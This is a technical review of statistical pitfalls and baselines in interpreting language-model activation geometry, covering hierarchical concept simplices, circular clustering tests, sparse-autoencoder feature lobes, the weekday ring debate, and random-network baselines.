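The plots look more convincing than this because the words gather around the corners, but random words do that too. Suppose that word vectors are independent, with a variance of 1 in each of 2,048 dimensions, and that a researcher averages 100 of them. Each word makes up a hundredth of the average, which is enough to tilt the average towards it. On a scale where the average lies at 1, those 100 words lie at about 1, give or take 0.22, and all other words lie at about 0, with the same spread. A plot in the plane of three such averages would show three distinct groups, even though the words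 in each group have nothing in common.

The size of the triangle is more informative than its existence. An informal repeat of the experiment with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also produced simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than the corners for animals.

### How whitening and shared words produce right angles

Park and colleagues whiten the word vectors before measuring angles because, in their theory, whitening estimates the inner product that puts independently adjustable concepts at right angles. Whitening doesn't change the model's output probabilities, but it pushes vectors in general towards right angles. It spreads the variance evenly over all directions, which, for a given total variance, makes the dot products of random pairs as small as possible on average.

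For example, suppose a cloud of points has a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others. The typical dot product of two random points, divided by their average squared length, is about 0.50 before whitening and about 0.10 after. Whitening can make a few hundred vectors almost exactly perpendicular to each other. It can't do this for all of Gemma's tokens, because there are 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, but most pairs still end up close to a right angle.

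A right angle between a parent and the step to its child has a further source, since every word in the child's list is also in the parent's list. Take six words whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. Park and colleagues use the example of a "child" that contains dog, sandwich and running, and a "parent" that adds France, scientist and diamond. If each concept's vector is the average of its words, the parent's squared length is 6 × (1/6)², or 1/6. The dot product of child and parent is 3 × (1/3) × (1/6), also 1/6. So

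parent · (child − parent) = 1/6 − 1/6 = 0

The right angle is exact, although the categories mean nothing.

### Park's reply and the new baselines

Park and colleagues added several baselines to a later version of their paper. In one, they gave each concept a randomly chosen parent, and the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child was far from 0. This answers the simplest form of the criticism, that all vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The step is the child's vector minus the parent's, so if parent and child were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine would be about −0.71 rather than 0.

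In another baseline, Park and colleagues kept the word lists the same but gave each word another word's vector. The right angles remained, as the six-word example predicts. They then reduced the overlap between lists by estimating each concept from an independently chosen 70% of its words. The cosines stayed close to 0 with the real vectors but moved away from 0 with the shuffled ones. Park and colleagues describe a cosine of −0.2 as highly nontrivial in so many dimensions.

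They also tested the concept vectors on new words. For each of 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and projected the other 30% onto it. The projections were near 1 for the held-out words and near 0 for random words. After shuffling, the held-out words' projections were also near 0. This is strong evidence that words in a real category share a component in Gemma's output matrix that words in a nonsense list would not. They report similar results for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B.

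The split-data test is weaker evidence for the right angles. If the word vectors are independent noise and each concept is an average, a 70% split gives a cosine of about −0.24 when the child has half as many words as the parent, and about −0.16 when it has a quarter as many. The random errors in the parent's average only partly reappear in the child's, so the dot product is too small to cancel the parent's squared length. Shuffled vectors would therefore give about −0.2 because shuffled categories share only noise, which is small compared with what real categories share.

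A made-up parent could pass the same test if its children were real categories. Suppose the vectors for "bird" and "tool" have length 1 and are at right angles. Their average, which represents a meaningless "bird or tool" parent, has a squared length of 1/2 and a dot product of 1/2 with "bird", so the step from the parent to "bird" is again perpendicular to the parent. This calculation uses simple averages, whereas Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate that also keeps the variation within a category small. Still, made-up parents would be a stricter baseline than shuffled words.

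Cosine similarity between sibling concepts is better evidence for a hierarchy. In Gemma, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a substantial cosine similarity, as expected if both contain an "animal" component. After shuffling, the similarities between siblings fell to about 0, while those between parents and children stayed high because their lists still overlapped.

### What remains contested

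Golechha and colleagues expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, and took the right angle between them in the plot as a sign that the method was misleading. One of the original authors replied that the plot never used an estimate of the "joy" vector. With both vectors estimated, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, well short of a right angle. The same author argued that the vectors need not be opposed, because a context can make words for both emotions more likely. This addresses the objection to the plot, but Golechha and colleagues remain concerned about the implications for steering a model from one emotion to the other.

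The choice of inner product is also open to dispute. When Park and colleagues centred the word vectors but didn't whiten them, they found that parent concepts were no longer at right angles to the steps to their children. They take this as support for whitening, since their theory predicts right angles only under the inner product that whitening gives. But the result is also consistent with whitening creating much of the pattern.

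They also report that adding a plant-to-animal direction to the final state raises the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, but changes those of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. These numbers are mostly a restatement of the geometry rather than an independent test of the theory, because the change in a logit difference is by definition a dot product between the direction and the word vectors, and they estimated the direction from all the words.

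Even if the hierarchy is real, the model may have no special mechanism for it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar geometry from how often words appear near each other. Words that are close in WordNet's tree occur together more often than chance predicts. In Nava and Wyart's fit for a small tree of organisms, this excess falls by about 70% with each extra step between words.

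A small example shows how a hierarchy follows. Give bird, fish, tree and flower a similarity of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with their sibling and 0.1 with the other two words. The main directions of this similarity matrix, with their eigenvalues, are

| Direction | Bird | Fish | Tree | Flower | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | + | + | + | + | 1.7 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 1.3 |
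| Bird against fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tree against flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0.5 |

The broad split comes after the shared direction, and the fine splits follow. Nava and Wyart prove this order for regular trees and confirm it in word2vec, a much simpler method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence. They also find it in Gemma's output matrix. Their result supports Park and colleagues' claim that the hierarchy exists, but their explanation is simpler, and in it the right angles are only approximate.

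The dispute concerns only the output matrix. Park and colleagues note that their whitening works only at the final layer and that the geometry of the inner layers is an open question, so none of these baselines can confirm a hierarchy seen in a plot of middle-layer activations.

### Circular testing

Suppose a researcher plots 1,000 activations from a single normally distributed cloud in ten dimensions, which contains no separate groups. The researcher thinks the dots thin out slightly in the middle, draws a line there, and labels the halves A and B. A probe trained on 800 of the points predicts the labels of the other 200 almost perfectly. The average positions of A and B differ by about 42 standard errors, and no shuffled labels score close to the real ones.

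If a researcher labels points by which side of a straight line they fall on in a PCA plot, a linear probe cannot fail to find the two groups, because that line is also a flat boundary in the original activation space. Testing on held-out points doesn't help, since the researcher labels them by the same line. Comparing with shuffled labels doesn't help either, because it only shows that the labels depend on the activations, which the researcher guaranteed by drawing the line. Groups drawn around islands on a t-SNE or UMAP plot have the same problem, although their boundaries in activation space may be curved.

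Statisticians call this double dipping. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, by Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), shows that it badly distorts ordinary tests. They drew 100 points from one round cloud in two dimensions, used an algorithm to divide them into three clusters, and tested whether two of the clusters had different averages. Over 2,000 such datasets, the p-values were far too small. They then split each dataset, clustered one part, assigned each point in the other part to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested only that second part, but the p-values were still far too small.

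*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that clustering itself forces the groups to differ, so a significant difference between them may be only a by-product of the clustering.

### Remedies for circular testing

The most reliable way to avoid circularity is to take the labels from outside the activations. For example, a researcher can label statements by truth, language or author without looking at the model. A milder form of circularity remains if the researcher colours the plot by 50 such labels and tests only the one that separates best. Each shuffled analysis then also has to try all 50 labels and keep the best score.

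If the idea came from the plot, fresh data can test it, but the labels must come from a source other than the old clusters. When one cluster seems to contain questions, for example, the researcher can write new questions and statements, matched for topic and length, and check whether their activations separate. Assigning new points to the old clusters by position would repeat the mistake that Gao, Bien and Witten demonstrated.

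A third approach reruns the whole pipeline on null data. The researcher generates random points with the same mean and covariance as the activations, clusters them, and trains a probe on the resulting labels. In the example above, this probe would also be almost perfect, so the original accuracy was not evidence that the clusters were real. The rerun has to repeat every step, including any PCA, the choice of the number of clusters and the selection of the best layer.

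Selective inference corrects the p-value itself. Instead of asking how often two groups without a real difference would be this far apart, it considers only datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters. Gao, Bien and Witten imagine sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres. They work out the set S of distances at which the algorithm would still return both clusters, and compute

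p = probability that the distance is at least as large as observed, given that it lies in S

In one of their examples, the centres are 4 apart, and the algorithm would return the same clusters as long as the centres were at least 2.8 apart.

Correcting a p-value for the fact that an algorithm chose the clusters can change it a lot. For two clusters of 10 points each in two dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each dimension and centres 2.2 apart, an ordinary test gives p = exp(−2.2²/0.4), or about 0.000006. If the algorithm would have found these clusters only at distances of 2 or more, the corrected value is exp(−(2.2² − 2²)/0.4), or about 0.12, so most of the apparent evidence came from the clustering.

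The exact result assumes normally distributed noise with a known variance that is the same in every direction. Activations are far from meeting these assumptions, and a direction with unusually high variance could produce a false positive. A significant result also shows only that the clusters have different underlying averages. The two halves of an evenly filled line have different averages too, so the researcher still has to check for a gap between the clusters.

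*Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach by testing one coordinate at a time, and covers both k-means and hierarchical clustering. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the clustering and reports substantially more power to detect real differences. But for activations with thousands of uneven dimensions, using labels from outside the model is usually simpler and easier to defend.

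### Feature lobes in Gemma 2

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector is called a feature, and a feature "fires" when it contributes to the sum. Earlier t-SNE plots had suggested that features with related meanings lie near each other. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested this pattern in *The Geometry of Concepts*, using labels that didn't come from the features' positions.

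They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens. For each pair of features, they counted the blocks in which both fired and computed the phi coefficient, which is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always fire together. If two features each fire in 10 of 100 blocks, and both fire in 8 of them, the phi coefficient is 0.78. An algorithm then divided the features into two or three "lobes" that tended to fire together, without using the directions of the features' vectors.

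On the t-SNE plot, the lobes occupied different regions. With three lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics, another on short messages and dialogue, and the third on scientific papers. Li and colleagues then tested the pattern on the original vectors in two ways:

- They clustered the features again by cosine similarity and measured how well these clusters matched the lobes. The match was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled cluster labels.
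- They trained a linear probe to predict a feature's lobe from its vector, using 80% of the features for training and 20% for testing. Its balanced accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average for random vectors of length 1.

This largely avoids circular testing, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the result. But the standard deviations measure how clearly the result differs from the baseline, not how distinct the lobes are. A probe could predict the lobes well even if they had no clear boundaries between them, and the algorithm would have returned two or three lobes either way.

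The baselines also don't rule out that the score may come from how sparse autoencoders work in general. A sparse autoencoder uses the activation to compute which features fire, and features with similar vectors probably respond to similar activations. Such features would then tend to fire together in almost any sparse autoencoder. Random vectors break that link, so they are easy to beat. A stronger baseline would train a second autoencoder on synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, find its lobes, and compare the scores.

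Li and colleagues did use a matched-covariance baseline for a different claim, that the features as a whole are clustered. They kept the 100 largest principal components and used distances between neighbouring features to estimate the entropy of the feature cloud, a measure of how spread out it is. They compared this estimate with the entropy of a normal distribution with the same covariance, which is the highest possible for that covariance. The features had lower entropy, especially in the middle layers, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence of strong clustering.

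The entropy comparison is less reliable than the lobe tests. The printed formula for the normal distribution's entropy adds the full logarithm of each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, where the standard formula adds half. Entropy estimates from neighbour distances can also be far off in 100 dimensions, even for data without clusters. Applying the same estimator to points drawn from the matched normal distribution would give both sides of the comparison the same kind of error. Even then, lower entropy could come from a curved or heavy-tailed cloud without separate groups.

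## How can rings and other curved shapes be tested?

To show that activations form a ring, a researcher has to establish that the points follow a certain order and that the last point lies next to the first. If the ring is supposed to represent a continuous quantity, positions between the known points must also represent values of that quantity. The standard tests don't check any of this directly. The best-studied example is the days of the week, which lie in calendar order around a circle in several language models. Recent experiments suggest that this circle works more like seven separate positions than a continuous range.

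### What the standard tests miss

An evenly filled ring has no separate groups for a silhouette score to measure. Dividing the ring's points into two halves still gives a score of about 0.41, for the same reason that dividing an unbroken line does. If the activations for each day form a tight clump, the score with days as labels is close to 1, but it would be just as high if the seven clumps lay along a line or in random places.

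A linear probe with two labels only cuts the ring into two arcs. It can separate the weekend from the other five days, or Monday from the rest, but it could also do this if the days were arranged in many other ways. Even seven perfect probes, one for each day, would not show which days are neighbours.

Cosine similarity is more useful if the researcher looks at each pair of days. We can average the activations for each day, subtract the mean of the seven averages, and compute the cosines between the centered averages. The table compares an ideal circle with seven points that are all the same distance from one another.

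| Days apart | Cosine on a circle | Cosine if all days are equidistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.17 |

With their mean subtracted, seven points evenly spaced around a circle have pairwise cosine similarities equal to the cosines of 360/7, 720/7 and 1,080/7 degrees. If the seven points are instead equidistant from each other, every pair has a similarity of −1/6. The circle's three values also average −1/6, so the average over all pairs is the same for both arrangements.

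A plot can also fail to distinguish a circle from a set of equidistant points. We can build seven equidistant points by giving each day of the week its own axis and placing it at 1 on that axis and 0 on the others. Monday is then no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. To plot the points, we number the days from 0 to 6 and multiply the coordinate on day k's axis by cos(2πk/7). The sum of these products is a point's horizontal position, and the same sum with sines is its vertical position. The days then form a regular heptagon in calendar order. Renumbering them gives an equally regular heptagon in any of the 360 possible circular orders. The seven points vary equally in six dimensions, so each of these planes keeps only a third of the variance between the days, whereas the plane of a true circle keeps all of it.

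Real activations will often fall between a circle and an equidistant arrangement. If each day's average is the sum of a circular part and an equally long equidistant part, at right angles to each other, the cosines are 0.23, −0.19 and −0.53 for days one, two and three apart. The calendar order is still visible, but the days no longer lie on a flat circle. Sampling noise also moves the cosines toward the equidistant pattern, because independent errors in thousands of dimensions are nearly equidistant.

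### How the weekday circle was found

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles while looking for concepts that need more than one direction. They started from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a dictionary of vectors. Describing a position on a circle takes two numbers, but training penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many features at once, so it tends to learn many features spaced around the circle, with only a few active for any input. Neighbouring features have similar vectors, so clustering the dictionary by cosine similarity should group them together.

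Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations using only the features in that cluster and plotted the result with PCA. They looked through roughly 500 of the clusters, and three showed circles, for days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and again found circles for days and months.

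Luck is a poor explanation for the circle of months, even though looking through so many plots makes a striking one easier to find by chance. The calendar fixes the order of the months in advance, and twelve months have 19,958,400 possible circular orders. The circles usually appeared on the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the features responded, so the overall shape is closer to a cone than a flat ring.

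### The separability and mixture indices

Two unrelated one-dimensional features can also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues defined two measures to rule out simpler explanations.

The separability index tests whether the plane is just two independent quantities side by side, such as latitude and longitude. It rotates the cloud of points and, at each angle, estimates the mutual information between the horizontal and vertical coordinates, which is how much knowing one helps to predict the other:

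I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) · log( p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b)) )

The index is the smallest value over all rotations. In practice, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid to estimate the probabilities. A round normal cloud scores 0 because its two coordinates are independent. Seven equally common points on an exact heptagon score about 1.95 bits because knowing one coordinate always narrows the other to at most two values. Four equally common points at the corners of a square also score 0, because two independent yes-or-no features would produce the same square. A perfect ring of four seasons would therefore fail this test.

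The mixture index tests whether the plane combines features that are never active together, such as one direction for each breed of dog. It looks for the straight band that holds the largest share of the points:

M = largest share of points with |v · f + c| < ε × √(average of (v · f + c)²)

Here f is a point in the plane, v and c set the band's position, and ε sets its width, which Engels and colleagues fixed at 0.1. A high value means many points lie almost on one line. Three tight clumps at the corners of a triangle score 67%, because a line can pass through two of them. Seven clumps on a heptagon score 29%, and an evenly filled circle scores about 22%.

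A true multi-dimensional feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The indices are useful for shortlisting, but several clusters with no obvious ring scored higher. The researcher also has to choose a plane before computing them. Seven equidistant days projected onto the plane described above would get exactly the same scores as a true circle, so the indices can't replace a table of similarities in the original activation space.

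### Calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues then asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for days and 144 for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 day questions and 125 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the geometry without being able to do the task.

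To test whether the circle affects the answers, they trained a circular probe on the first five principal components of the activations at the day's token. The probe is a linear regression with two outputs for day number α:

cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7)

The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circular plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components.

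The circle from the sparse autoencoder gave similar results at layer 8 of Mistral. The original answer's logit minus the new answer's averaged −2.58 with the circular probe and −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane, where a negative number means that the intervention favoured the new answer. At layer 6, without refitting, the probe had almost no effect (0.03), while the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32. A circle that works at several layers is less likely to be an artefact of a single regression.

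They also placed activations at many other positions in the plane, from the centre to twice the circle's radius. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle. These experiments are good evidence that the position in the plane influences the answer, but they don't establish whether the model calculates by rotating around the circle.

### The case for a continuous ring

In the first plots by Engels and colleagues, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. In the Mistral plots, however, the word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. To look for intermediate times, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early phrases moved slightly towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. They concluded that the circle represents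 time as continuous.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, added evidence from behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 8B similar questions, averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. When they moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's probabilities shifted gradually through Tuesday and Wednesday. Probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they moved the activation in a straight line between the same endpoints.

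Distances along the curve also correlated with distances between the model's output distributions at 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. But these are distances between the seven averages, so the correlation is not evidence about what lies between them.

### Sensitivity around the ring

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) directly tested the gaps between the days on the ring. Earlier research had found that a small change to a naturally occurring activation often has little effect on later layers, while the same change to an unnatural activation can have a large one. Sensitivity should therefore be roughly even around the ring if the whole ring is natural to the model, but low at the seven days and higher between them if only the days are.

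In one experiment, researchers used 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each filled in with all seven days of the week. They fitted a closed curve through the days' average activations at layer 2, moved the activation at the day's token along this curve in equal steps, and recorded the effect at the full stop. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output hardly changed near each day's average and changed quickly between days. These changes became sharper at later layers.

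They also computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each number at layer 28 changes when each number at layer 2 changes by a tiny amount. The overall sensitivity (the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries) had seven minima, each centred on a day. These low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The next table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

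| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Overall size of the Jacobian | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the effect is large along the ring and modest in other directions, while in GPT-2 XL it appears only along the ring.

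The seven steps might merely reflect the seven weekday words in the vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues chose sentences that don't call for a day as the next word, so weekdays received only about 2% of the probability, compared with 74% for the arithmetic questions. When they also removed all the weekday tokens from the output and measured again, the pattern weakened considerably, but seven peaks remained. The tokens that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday words, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of weekdays than those of random tokens were.

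The staircase also appeared with the arithmetic questions when Gupta and colleagues changed the activation at the day's token in layer 2. The response was smooth when they changed the activation at the answer position in layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. Layer 28 is close to the output, so a gradual change in the activation there turns almost directly into a gradual change in the logits. A smooth response at that layer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between two days.

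### Time, uncertainty and ordinary text

A staircase could still be compatible with a continuous ring if some inputs naturally fall in the gaps. Gupta and colleagues looked for such inputs in three ways.

They gave Llama sentences like "It was [time] on [day]" with 22 different clock hours. Early hours moved the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If each day filled its share of the circle, with noon in the middle, times close to midnight should move the activation by about 26 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size to those caused by the clock hours.

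Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the days. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far outside the ring, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by 1.1 hours in one direction and 1.8 in the other. Llama therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

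Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five degrees of preference between the two days. As the preference became more balanced, activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed on the spoke (the line from the centre) of one day or the other. At an even split they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence committed to one day. Because the evenly split sentences formed two clumps, one on each spoke, their average could still fall between the two days, where no activation lies, so Gupta and colleagues examined the clumps separately. Five other wordings of the uncertainty gave the same pattern, although the spokes of adjacent days were too close together for the clumps to separate cleanly.

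The text before a weekday can hide the gaps between days on the ring. In 32,799 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, activations for the same day were scattered over 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues then made seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the final day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clumps, because the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating the ring.

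Seven clumps are to be expected at a weekday token, because the residual stream there starts from the vector for one of seven words. Intermediate values, if they exist, may be more likely at positions where the model has to work out a day from other information. The uncertainty test covers one such position, but most of the evidence comes from the weekday token itself.

### Where the two studies agree

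Gupta and colleagues don't dispute that the circle exists. Like Engels and colleagues, they find the seven days in calendar order, with small shifts for early and late times. Engels and colleagues had already pointed out that ordinary weekday activations leave the space between days empty.

The studies disagree about whether the small shifts mean that the circle represents continuous time. The later study has the stronger case, because it compares the shifts with unrelated phrases and tests the shifts' effect on predicted hours. However, the original plots came from Mistral and the time-of-day test used Llama, so it isn't an exact repeat. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations, and that high sensitivity between days could depend partly on how the curve was fitted. The word "weekend" also doesn't fit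 neatly into a representation with only seven positions.

The result may not extend to other curves. Days of the week are discrete, so there is little reason for a model to represent a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday. Colours and ages have intermediate values, which a model could represent continuously.

### Leaving a day out

A regression onto sine and cosine coordinates suits rings better than a yes-or-no probe, but it can fit a circle that isn't there. If the activations for the seven days of the week are all equally far apart, they have no circular order, yet a regression using all six dimensions they span fits every possible order perfectly. With only five of those dimensions, comparable to the five components in Engels and colleagues' probe, the average R² for a random order would still be about 0.83.

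Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this, because the same seven days appear in training and testing. The researcher has to leave out a whole day, fit the regression to the other six and predict where the missing day belongs. If the days form a true circle, the prediction is correct. If each day is instead equally far from every other, the regression with the smallest weights that fit the six days predicts the average of their positions for the seventh. The seven positions on the circle add up to zero, so this average lies directly opposite the correct position, at a sixth of the radius from the center.

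In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe built from sine waves could identify days and months left out of its training. In all six models, it identified 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months, while an older probe identified 3 to 7 days and 5 to 10 months. The new probe always failed on the first item in the list, even after they reversed the list so that Sunday or December came first, so the fault lies in the probe. However, the frequency of its waves was not fixed, and a very slow wave is almost a straight line over seven days. Its success therefore shows that the days follow a regular order, but not that Sunday lies next to Monday.

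The right period can also differ from the obvious one. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, fitted circular probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it answered calendar questions. The probes recovered the weekday circle, which has a period of 7, at the day's token. At the last token, they did not recover it reliably until layers 22 to 25, although the model had combined the day and the number by layer 18. At layer 18, the activations followed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary addition. A researcher who tested only a period of 7 at that layer could have missed these circles.

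### Checking order and comparing shapes

Researchers can check the order of the days without choosing a plane. Gupta and colleagues computed the shortest closed route through the seven average activations in the full space, and it visited the days in calendar order. Only one of the 360 possible routes does so, which makes a match by chance unlikely.

Seven points along a straight line can also pass this test, because going from Monday to Sunday and straight back is as short as any other closed route. PCA plots of random walks also keep successive points in order, but on an open arch. To show that a ring closes, the researcher also has to check that Sunday is about as far from Monday as other neighbouring days are from each other. In the plane that Gupta and colleagues measured, all neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, close to the 51 degrees of an evenly spaced circle.

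It helps to compare several shapes on the same activations, because a circle may fit well even when a line fits better. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues developed a method for this in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025). They applied it to concepts of time and found that different concepts formed circles, lines or clusters, and that these shapes were stable across model families and sizes.

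The gaps between points are easier to test for a concept with real intermediate values, such as age, than for weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues found that ages lie along an open curve. A researcher could fit such a curve using only the ages 20, 30, 40 and 50, then check whether activations for 25, 35 and 45 fall near it and in the right places. Moving an activation along the curve from 20 to 30 should also make 25 the most likely answer at about the halfway point. The researcher should try this at an early layer as well as a late one.

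## Does the model use the structure that the tests confirm?

Suppose a plot shows true and false statements on opposite sides, and a probe confirms the split on new examples, well above every baseline. Probes, cosine similarities and clustering scores use only activations and labels, so they can show that the activations contain the split, but not that training put it there or that later layers depend on it when they compute an answer. To check the role of training, a researcher has to compare the model with an untrained network. To check whether later layers depend on the split, the researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

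### Geometry that comes from the inputs

The activations of an untrained network can form clusters even though its weights are random. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random numbers with 4,096 outputs, scaled so that lengths stay the same on average. The squared distance between two inputs then typically changes by only about √(2/4,096), or 2%, so any groups in the inputs remain in the outputs.

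Repeated words in text can make activations cluster, even in a transformer with random weights. The transformer assigns the same starting vector to every occurrence of a token, so activations for the same token tend to lie near one another. Chemistry texts share words such as "acid" and "molecule", so the averages of their activations can also cluster by topic.

To find out how much of the structure comes from the inputs, the researcher runs the same inputs through the same architecture with random weights and repeats every test. If the untrained network scores as high as the trained one, the score is not evidence that training produced the structure. The trained model may still use that structure, since later layers can learn to use structure that comes from the inputs. A structure that appears only after training may be a by-product that no later layer uses.

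Some structure can't come from the inputs. Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement for each city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so the country's name alone doesn't show whether a statement is true. An untrained network has no record of which city lies in which country, so a probe on its activations should do no better than chance on cities it wasn't trained on. The probe might do better if the researcher randomised the layers but kept the trained token vectors, because the vectors for "Paris" and "France" may already be related.

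### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this baseline to sparse autoencoders, the networks that rebuild each activation from a few dictionary vectors. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

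- the ordinary trained model
- the model's published starting weights, before any training
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers that match the mean and variance of the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained token vectors and output matrix left in place
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives each occurrence of a token a new random starting vector.

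For each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters read examples of text on which the feature fired and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the feature fires on the highlighted words in other examples. An accurate description gives these judgments a high AUROC.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest model. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations were also broadly similar for all versions except the noise control.

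The descriptions of features in the random networks could still be correct. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fired on the word "trainers" and another on "papers", which makes them easy to describe. To compare such features with more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in randomised models it tended to stay low. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

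Heap and colleagues' result concerns average scores, which don't distinguish features produced by training from features that come from the tokens. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite two studies in which the baseline did show a difference, one on single-layer transformers and one on models of chess games.

Other measures separate trained from untrained networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for meaningful features in the raw dimensions of three models. The average score, where chance is 0.5, was 0.801 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for the same architecture with random weights. For Gemma 3-4B the scores were 0.763 and 0.603, and for Mistral 7B they were 0.844 and 0.679. The paper attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between token vectors. Comparing the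 trained scores with 0.5 would therefore overstate the effect of training.

### Random dictionaries on trained models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. Its encoder determines which features fire, and its decoder contains the dictionary vectors. One baseline fixed the decoder at random values, and another did the same with the encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each dictionary vector change during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

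They trained these versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the main comparisons, the baselines explained 0.79 of the variance and the fully trained autoencoders explained 0.85. In the same order, the scores were 0.87 and 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 and 0.72 for probes on single features, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test swaps feature values so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still treats its people as French speakers.

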